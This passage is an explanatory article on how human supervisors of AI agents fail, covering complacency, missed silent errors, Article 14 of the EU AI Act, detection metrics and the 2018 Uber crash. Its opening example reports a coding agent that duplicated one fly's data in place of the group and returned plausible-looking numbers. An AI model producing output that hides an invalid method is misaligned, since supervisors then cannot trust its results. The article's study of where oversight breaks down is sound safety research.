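# Complacency, Vigilance and Recovery Failures in Human Supervision of Autonomous Agents

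## What a human supervisor of an AI agent does, and where it can fail

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings without a person dictating each step. A coding agent, for example, reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands and tests the result. Its supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting its errors, and is often also the user who wanted the task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give this double role as one reason supervision is difficult, because the same person has to pursue a goal and judge the safety of every step towards it.

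Supervisors fail in three recognised ways. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has performed well for a while. A vigilance failure is an inability to keep detecting rare errors over a long watch or a large volume of work. A recovery failure occurs when the agent has already gone wrong and the supervisor cannot stop it, work out what it did or restore a good state. Most of these ideas come from older research on aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) restates one of them, Bainbridge's 1983 observation that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial and the human less skilled at providing it.

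### One session, and three points at which to supervise it

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent session from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small LED switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The researchers asked the agent to compare the flies' movement with the light on and with it off. The agent produced a tidy output file, with numbers within the tolerance the researchers had set. They found the fault only when they traced how the agent had reached those numbers. The laboratory's rule is to average the data for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent had duplicated the data from one heavily labelled fly to stand in for all the others. This method was invalid, and the answer was right only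 because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group mean.

An agent of this kind works in a loop between instruction and output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one of the coding agents that the laboratory tests, lists three phases, which are gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The phases blend together and repeat until the task is done. A person can step in before an action, during the run or after it.

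**Approving actions beforehand.** Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode for Claude Code, in which the program pauses with an approval request before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and waits for the user to allow or refuse. In the current default setting, a second model reviews these actions instead of the user. The user can also ask for a plan and approve it before the agent edits anything. Neither check was certain to catch the fly error. A plan to average speeds across the flies would have been correct, but the agent would still have departed from it. A request to run the finished analysis would have looked the same however the code did the averaging, so only someone who read the code could have seen the error.

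While the agent works, the supervisor follows its actions and interim results and interrupts if something looks wrong. The laboratory's lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a check that a supervisor could use for this, from a task in which an agent labels when a fly's leg is planted or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of leg position, one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. The check is quick, but the researcher also pointed out an error it can miss. The programming language Python numbers data from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame, while the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

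**Reviewing afterwards.** The supervisor lets the agent finish and then inspects the output, often as a list of changed lines. This was the check that worked in the fly case, because the researchers examined the procedure as well as the output.

A supervisor who is careful at one of these points may be careless at another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The researchers relied on self-reports and did not intend the sample to be representative. Code review cannot make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

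Supervisors oversee an agent at several stages of its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, found that supervision is a set of improvised practices that begins when developers configure the agent and plan the task, and continues through verification. In the project that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examined, the operator delegated both the writing and the reviewing of code to agents, so human control had to come from something other than reading all the code.

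### From noticing an error to restoring a good state

To correct an error, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent has done, decide whether to intervene, and then stop the agent and restore a good state. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar control loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes and then monitors the effect. For agents, it helps to treat stopping and restoring as separate parts of the intervention. While a wrong recommendation may only need to be rejected, halting an agent doesn't recover the files it deleted or correct the records it altered.

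Each step has its own preconditions. Monitoring, according to Gaube and colleagues, requires that the relevant information is available and that the person detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help must be available in time. A supervisor who fails at any step does not complete the correction. If a supervisor succeeded at each of the five steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 59% of the time.

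Complacency makes supervision fail at the first step, noticing, because the supervisor does not look at evidence that is on the screen or one click away. A vigilance failure also prevents noticing, but in this case the supervisor is looking and still misses the error. Recovery failures occur during understanding, stopping and restoring, when the supervisor knows that something is wrong but cannot tell which files the agent changed, or halts it after the data are gone. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of searching for evidence or despite contrary evidence, can impair both noticing and deciding. These failures can look identical from the outside because all an observer sees is that a harmful action went through while a person was nominally in charge.

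### Four conditions for effective oversight

The chain describes what a supervisor does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of a person before that person can do it. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they propose four conditions, all of them necessary:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
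- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

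On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. A user who has a stop button but no usable view of what the agent is doing is therefore not morally responsible for the harm in this sense, regardless of the terms of service.

A supervisor needs the right intentions, and these are harder to maintain when the supervisor is also the user. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. A developer with a deadline is in a similar position when deciding whether to interrupt an agent that seems to be making progress.

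The conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues concede that words such as "sufficient" leave much open. They argue that this vagueness is justified because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough for a given use. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one works.

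### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

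The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
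- intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their own conditions. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting require epistemic access. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the text. They find the mention of automation bias out of place because it singles out one psychological effect among many, including exhaustion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of that mention and note that providers have the duty to enable awareness of the bias. This is a modest demand, since an overseer can know about automation bias and still approve the wrong action.

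The article also fits some systems better than others. "Reverse the output" has a clear meaning for a credit score, but for an agent that has made fifty changes across several connected systems, it sets recovery as the goal without specifying what would make it possible.

The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields concerned. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article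 14*. Even then, the article will not cover a coding agent in an ordinary software firm unless its use counts as high-risk.

### Measuring how well a supervisor detects errors

Researchers can use signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s for decisions based on noisy evidence, to measure how well a supervisor notices problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in AI output.

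Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The supervisor stops 8 of the harmful actions (hits) and lets 2 through (misses). The supervisor also stops 50 of the 990 harmless actions (false alarms). The hit rate *H* is 8/10, or 0.80, and the false alarm rate *F* is 50/990, or about 0.05.

Two different qualities produce these rates. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the supervisor needs before objecting. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, in which *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution:

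*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2 = −(0.84 − 1.64) / 2 ≈ 0.4

In the model, every action gives the supervisor some impression of wrongness, and harmful actions give a stronger one on average. The measure *d′* is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions from harmful and harmless actions. The measure *c* is the distance from the midpoint of those averages to the supervisor's threshold for objecting. A *c* of zero means no bias, and a positive value means a reluctance to object.

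This supervisor is quite good, but only 8 of the 58 objections are correct, about one in seven. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct objections. The table compares this supervisor with three invented supervisors who face the same 1,000 actions.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | *d′* | *c* | Correct objections | All decisions correct |
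|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 8 of 58 | 94.8% |
| More reluctant to object | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5 of 12 | 98.8% |
| Less able to tell the difference | 5 | 210 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 of 215 | 78.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | none | 99.0% |

The reluctant supervisor and the less able one both miss half of the harmful actions, but for unrelated reasons. Better information about the agent might help the less able supervisor. The reluctant one can already tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and needs a reason to intervene on weaker evidence. Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is a poor measure of supervision because the person who approves everything gets the best score.

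*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (*d′*) did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendation used a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to declare the theme present than people who worked alone. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as the unaided group. Greater knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but did not protect against the shift. The experiment shows that an interface can shift a person's criterion, but because the participants were solving word puzzles, it does not show how large the shift would be when people supervise an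 agent.

Both measures require someone to know which actions were harmful. In live work, nothing distinguishes the 2 misses from the rest of the 942 approvals, so a hit rate can be measured only if someone plants known errors or audits the approvals later. The estimate is also rough with only 10 harmful actions, because one fewer hit would lower *d′* from 2.5 to 2.2. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor judged the evidence before every approval, but they may have approved some actions without reading them.

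## Complacency: checking a reliable agent too little

When a supervisor approves actions without reading them, the relevant measure is how often they check, not their sensitivity or criterion. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and performance observably suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a malfunction or notices it late.

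The second element requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Under the third, a developer who approves fifty harmless commands without reading them has not been complacent, because nothing has gone wrong yet. For agents, it is more useful to count the unread approvals themselves, since the next command may delete a database.

Complacency is a pattern of checking a system, which makes it different from trust, an attitude towards the system. The two often go together, but a developer can distrust an agent and still approve its commands without checking them because a release is due, or trust it and still read every command because the employer insists. Complacency also differs from laziness, since the experiments found it in people who were busy with other work. Automation bias concerns how people treat a system's output, for example when they review code or an analysis.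 Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention, and in practice a missed error often fits both.

### Why competing tasks matter

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the simulated aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel, while an automated routine monitored the system gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

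The researchers varied the routine's reliability, or the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it stayed constant, either high (87.5%, or 14 of 16 malfunctions) or low (56.25%, or 9 of 16). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching about a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about four-fifths in the variable group.

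This result doesn't quite show that good performance lulls supervisors, though people usually cite it as proof. The constant condition included people whose routine performed poorly, missing nearly half of all malfunctions. Predictability seems to matter as well as reliability, because a routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it.

In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task. They caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The usual explanation is that tasks compete for attention. When someone neglects the tracking task, the aircraft immediately drifts off target, whereas a glance at the gauges usually reveals nothing. People with several tasks therefore learn to check the gauges less, but people who only monitor the gauges have no other task to attend to.

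If this explanation is right and attention moved from the gauges to the other tasks, performance on those tasks should have improved. In a later experiment with twelve people, researchers found no evidence of such a trade-off. They had moved the automated gauges to the centre of the display, in case participants had been neglecting the edge of the screen, but monitoring was still inefficient under constant reliability. The wider literature still supports the basic pattern, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

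A developer who answers email while a coding agent runs, or who runs four agents at once, is working under the conditions that produced the effect. Using the time an agent saves for other work puts supervisors in the conditions in which they check least.

### RoboLeader: does an explanation make people check?

Supervisors of agents often judge proposals instead of watching gauges. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, tested something close to an approval request. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject.

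Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six proposals per mission, and two of them were wrong. Messages from command contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones, for example that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Once the participant had acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they decided, so they never had to guess before the convoy reached danger.

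Wright and colleagues divided the 60 participants into three groups. The first received only RoboLeader's recommendation, the second also received its reason, and the third also received the reason and the age of the information behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on both routes, and the groups that received reasons got fuller explanations.

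The table gives the average number of mistakes per person over three missions. The rejection figures for the first experiment are calculated from the total scores that Wright and colleagues published.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6), first experiment | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6), second experiment | Right proposals rejected (of 12), first experiment | Right proposals rejected (of 12), second experiment |
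|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 3.75 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, participants who received a reason accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong proposals. Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because nobody had told participants how to interpret a report that was four hours old. Participants who received the reason alone made the fewest mistakes and also rated RoboLeader lower on trust and usability than the other groups did.

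In the second experiment, the fuller map alone reduced wrong acceptances from 3.25 to 1.00, and reasons made no significant difference. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings reduces complacent behaviour. But people with the fuller map also rejected more than three of the twelve correct proposals, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment (right-hand columns). The map may therefore have made people more likely to reject proposals in general, whether right or wrong.

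The signal detection formulas can separate the two effects. For the groups that received only a recommendation, *d′* is about 1.5 in both experiments, while *c* falls from about 0.9 to −0.2. By this estimate, the fuller map made people more willing to object but no better at telling wrong proposals from right ones. Adding the reason in the first experiment, however, raised *d′* from about 1.5 to about 2.3. These figures are rough, since they come from group averages and compare different people, but they are a reason not to judge an interface only by how many bad proposals its users let through.

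The second experiment also distinguished trust from complacency. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency rejected fewer wrong proposals than low scorers did, yet rated RoboLeader less trustworthy.

Wright and colleagues counted every acceptance of a wrong proposal as complacent behaviour, though they acknowledge that this is automation bias in decision-making. The count is an imperfect measure of complacency because it can't distinguish a person who never read the message from command from one who read it and deferred to RoboLeader anyway. Response times did not resolve this. Wright and colleagues expected quick decisions to indicate complacency, but in the first experiment the group with the fewest wrong acceptances also made them fastest.

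Another difficulty with the first experiment is that the researchers told participants the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. Someone who believed this had no safety reason to reject any detour, and may have decided that careful reading wasn't worth the trouble. Whether that was complacent depends on how much checking the situation called for.

### How much checking is enough

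Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a general version of this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that a missed failure does not prove that a person checked too little. People can look at only one display at a time, so even someone who checks optimally will sometimes miss a signal on another display. To show complacency, a researcher must work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often. Moray later called a person who checks at the optimal rate "eutactic" and one who checks more than necessary "sceptical".

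In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. The best strategy in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to existing data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas people lulled by good performance should get worse. They concluded that complacency did not fit this pattern, so the standard explanation for the poor monitoring looks doubtful, at least in these data.

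For an agent that proposes separate actions, a simple cost rule gives a first estimate of the optimum. Checking an action pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check detects the error, *L* is the loss that detection would prevent, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $5 of a developer's time and has a 0.6 chance of detecting an error that would cost $2,000. If the agent makes errors in 1% of its actions, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $12, so the check pays. At an error rate of 0.3% the saving is $3.60, and it doesn't. The break-even rate is $5 / (0.6 × $2,000), or about 0.42%.

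On these figures, a supervisor of the better agent is right to check nothing. Over 1,000 actions the agent will make about three errors, which cost $6,000. Checking every action would cost $5,000 and prevent only $3,600 of that loss. Yet when colleagues discover one of the three errors, they will probably call the supervisor complacent.

The rule is only as good as its inputs, however, and two of them are easy to get wrong.

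**Stakes that differ between actions.** Averaging the stakes can hide the few actions that are worth checking. Suppose an error would cost $1,000 in 990 of the actions and $101,000 in the other ten, perhaps because those ten touch a live customer database. The average is still $2,000, so at a 0.3% error rate, checking is still not worthwhile under the rule. But when the rule is applied to each kind of action separately, the database actions are worth checking, because a check saves an expected $182 or so on each of them, compared with $1.80 on a routine action. Checking only the ten database actions costs $50 and saves about $1,800. A supervisor who checks little overall may therefore be doing well or badly, depending on which actions they check.

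An agent's error rate can change when its developer updates the underlying model or when the user moves on to a kind of task that the agent handles less well. If the rate rises from 0.3% to 1%, checking everything becomes worthwhile, but a supervisor who has stopped checking won't find out. Even someone who reads 50 of the next 1,000 actions has only about a 26% chance of detecting any errors at the new rate.

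By the same arithmetic, a run of checks that finds no errors is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If a supervisor has a 0.6 chance of detecting each error and finds none in 40 actions, the error rate could still be as high as 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.42%, the supervisor would need about 1,200 checks in a row without finding an error, at a cost of $6,000. These figures assume that errors occur independently and at a steady rate, which favors the agent.

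Each check may stop an error and also gives some evidence about how often errors occur. The rule counts only the first benefit, so it recommends too little checking when an agent is new or has recently changed. Moray and Inagaki are right that less checking is not always a mistake, but few supervisors know *p* or *q* well enough to show that their own level of checking is right.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

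In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a label that investigators mistake for an explanation. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Definitions tend to substitute equally vague words, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking complacency into measurable parts. As a result, no observation could prove the diagnosis wrong, and investigators can apply it to almost any accident.

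Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the concept of complacency and related ones, including situation awareness and mental workload. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that the concepts yield falsifiable predictions, and that researchers can distinguish them from the performance they are meant to explain.

The 1993 experiment partly supports both sides. Detection could have been equal across the conditions it compared, and in the single-task version it was, so the claim was open to disproof. But Parasuraman and colleagues inferred poor monitoring from missed failures, an inference that Dekker and Hollnagel reject. The reply to them is much stronger when researchers also record where people look or what they open, because the evidence of too little checking then no longer depends on the missed failures. Software that logs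 which files a coding agent's supervisor opened before approving a change produces such a record.

Even when complacency can be measured, a diagnosis of it can serve to blame the wrong person, because it places the fault in the operator's state of mind. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

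### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system was controlling the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the road was dry and lit by street lights, and the system had been in control for about 19 minutes before the crash.

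The system's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported, but it kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these features behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI. The car instead began to slow gradually, and it alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody could have reacted in that time, so the only real safeguard was an operator who was already watching the road.

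The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of visual distraction by a personal phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had told investigators that they were monitoring the system's interface, but Fortune (2019) reported that they were watching a video.

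Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity does not hold here, because an inward-facing camera recorded the operator looking away, so the evidence of poor monitoring did not depend on the crash. Moray and Inagaki's demand for an optimal monitoring rate is also easy to meet. A glance at the road takes almost no effort and missing a hazard could kill someone, so no plausible standard would allow an operator to watch a video. Even so, "watching a video" describes what this operator did better than "complacency" does. The laboratory mechanism is also an imperfect match, because the operator chose the competing task.

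The concept is more useful for explaining what Uber should have expected. If people who monitor a mostly reliable system tend to look away, their employer can plan for it. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Uber could have reviewed its operators' behavior but rarely did. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency" among the contributing causes. The investigators thus used the concept to extend responsibility from the operator to the company.

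Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber or its officials (Streetsblog SF, 2019), and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's term fits that outcome only partly, because the operator had a working brake and steering wheel and a view of the road. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

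## Missing errors in an agent's finished work

A person who reviews an agent's finished work can miss an error even while paying attention, unlike the operator in the Uber car, who was not watching the road. The reviewer can read the code, run tests and still approve a faulty result because none of those checks could have revealed the fault. This happens most easily with silent errors, which trigger no visible warning. The duplicated fly data was a silent error because the program ran and its numbers fell within the tolerance.

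In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent errors in a coding agent's work and recorded how people reviewed it. One of their tasks shows why a sensible test may miss such an error.

### A test that faulty code passes

In the billing task, participants asked the agent for a function that calculates what each club member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The researchers had arranged for the agent's code to ignore refunds as well. The table shows three tests a reviewer might run, with invented amounts.

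| Test | Total from correct code | Total from faulty code | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

Suppose a reviewer reads the requirements, picks one that the code might plausibly get wrong, and tests it with a cancelled charge. Faulty code can still pass, because a test gives evidence about an error only if correct and faulty code would produce different results.

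Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the code mishandles refunds. Correct code and faulty code are both certain to pass the cancelled-charge test, so after a pass the chance is

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

which is where it started. Repeating the test ten times would leave it at 20%. The test has no chance of detecting this error, so under the cost rule for checking it can't pay for itself by finding it. A reviewer who isn't thinking about refunds, however, sees a growing list of passed tests.

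### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

To describe this gap, Dissanayake and colleagues use "oversight" in three senses:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to gather evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running their own tests or questioning the agent.
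- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the planted error.

Someone who runs the cancelled-charge test and confidently hands over the billing code scores well on perceived and behavioural oversight but fails on effective oversight. The researchers had found milder versions of this in interviews with 12 regular AI users. One described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked.

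Dissanayake and colleagues score only the outcome, so their meaning of "effective" is narrower than the one in Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. As with Moray and Inagaki's point about complacency, a missed error does not prove that someone reviewed badly. A poor reviewer will also sometimes find the error by chance.

### Where reviewers went wrong

The experiment had 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent error and one that visibly failed. Participants could not hand over a program until it passed automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Programs with silent errors passed the checks, while the visibly faulty programs failed and came with a comment pointing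 out the problem.

Participants resolved the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Of the 43 tasks in which they failed, they gave 34 (79%) a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review had progressed:

| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic further checks | 23 |
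| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the error | 28 |

The six cases in the first row can reasonably be called complacency. In 28 of the 43 failures, though, participants checked further but produced nothing that would have exposed the error. Many reran the example they had been given or told the agent to "check" its work without specifying what to examine. These participants needed a better idea of what could be wrong, and asking them for more effort might not have helped.

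Participants made further checks in roughly 92% of tasks in each round. In the second round, however, they produced evidence that revealed the error in 20 tasks, up from 15, and recognised the error in 19, up from 11. Only the gains in recognising and fixing errors were statistically significant after adjustment for differences between tasks.

Between rounds, participants saw which of their first three programs were wrong. One said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. People would therefore probably do worse in ordinary work than in the second round, because nobody promptly points out silent errors there. Practice may also have helped, and the design cannot separate its effect from that of the feedback.

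The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing error, but only one of 12 resolved an error in a task about merging overlapping classes in a timetable. The timetable code also merged back-to-back classes, so a test would expose the error only if one class ended at the exact minute the next began. Participants were nearly as confident about the timetable program (4.1 on average) as about the billing program (4.5).

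The exercises were also short, each with a single function. A real change may span many files, and its reviewer may not have a brief that lists every requirement. But a professional reviewing familiar code may know from experience where it tends to break.

### What distinguished successful reviews

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Participants who found an error then had to repair the code and test it again, so the difference does not show that slower review is better. They also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task, 8.7 minutes against 6.1, but caught far fewer errors in it.

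In successful reviews, participants spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading the code or working out what could go wrong during these pauses, though a log of keystrokes cannot confirm that. Typing speed and the distance the cursor travelled did not distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-error tasks, they made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute in successful reviews than in failed ones (147 against 167). But the 16 people who resolved one silent error and missed the other made more fixations per minute in their successful review. Because the difference reversed when the same person's reviews were compared, fixation rate is a poor sign of good oversight. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch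 did not differ reliably between successes and failures, so employers hoping to monitor reviewers' attention with sensors have reason to be cautious.

Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they had resolved the silent error. In the first round it averaged 4.30 among those who had and 4.12 among those who had not. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 and 3.49. The 16 people with one success and one failure rated their successful review almost a full point higher for thoroughness. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Participants gave the ratings after finishing, so someone who had just found a bug had good reason to feel thorough.

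Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agent tools had no detectable association with success. This fits the billing example, where a reviewer needs to realize that refunds might be wrong, which frequent use of agents doesn't teach.

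Checking can even strengthen a false belief. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then researched the question online. Their confidence in the model's answers rose after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Unlike the programmers, they could search the whole internet for contrary evidence. A reviewer who starts from a plausible answer may find material that agrees with it and treat that agreement as verification.

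### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that a visible failure reminded them that the agent makes mistakes. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The researchers suggest that a single success may be enough to undo the extra care. They call the evidence suggestive, and caution is warranted because the 11 tasks came from only six people. A difference of this size would be fairly unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.046), and it remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but a few different results would have changed it considerably.

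The 9% figure is also too low to be explained by a warning that simply wore off. Participants resolved about two in five silent errors when the silent error came before the visible failure in its round, and performance should have returned to about that level. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people trust the agent more than they did at first, but the small sample could explain the figure equally well. The comparison is also weak because every participant had already seen a visible failure before the second round began. The experiment gives some reason to check the work that follows a failure more carefully, but too little evidence to say how long the extra care lasts.

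### When both answers are defensible

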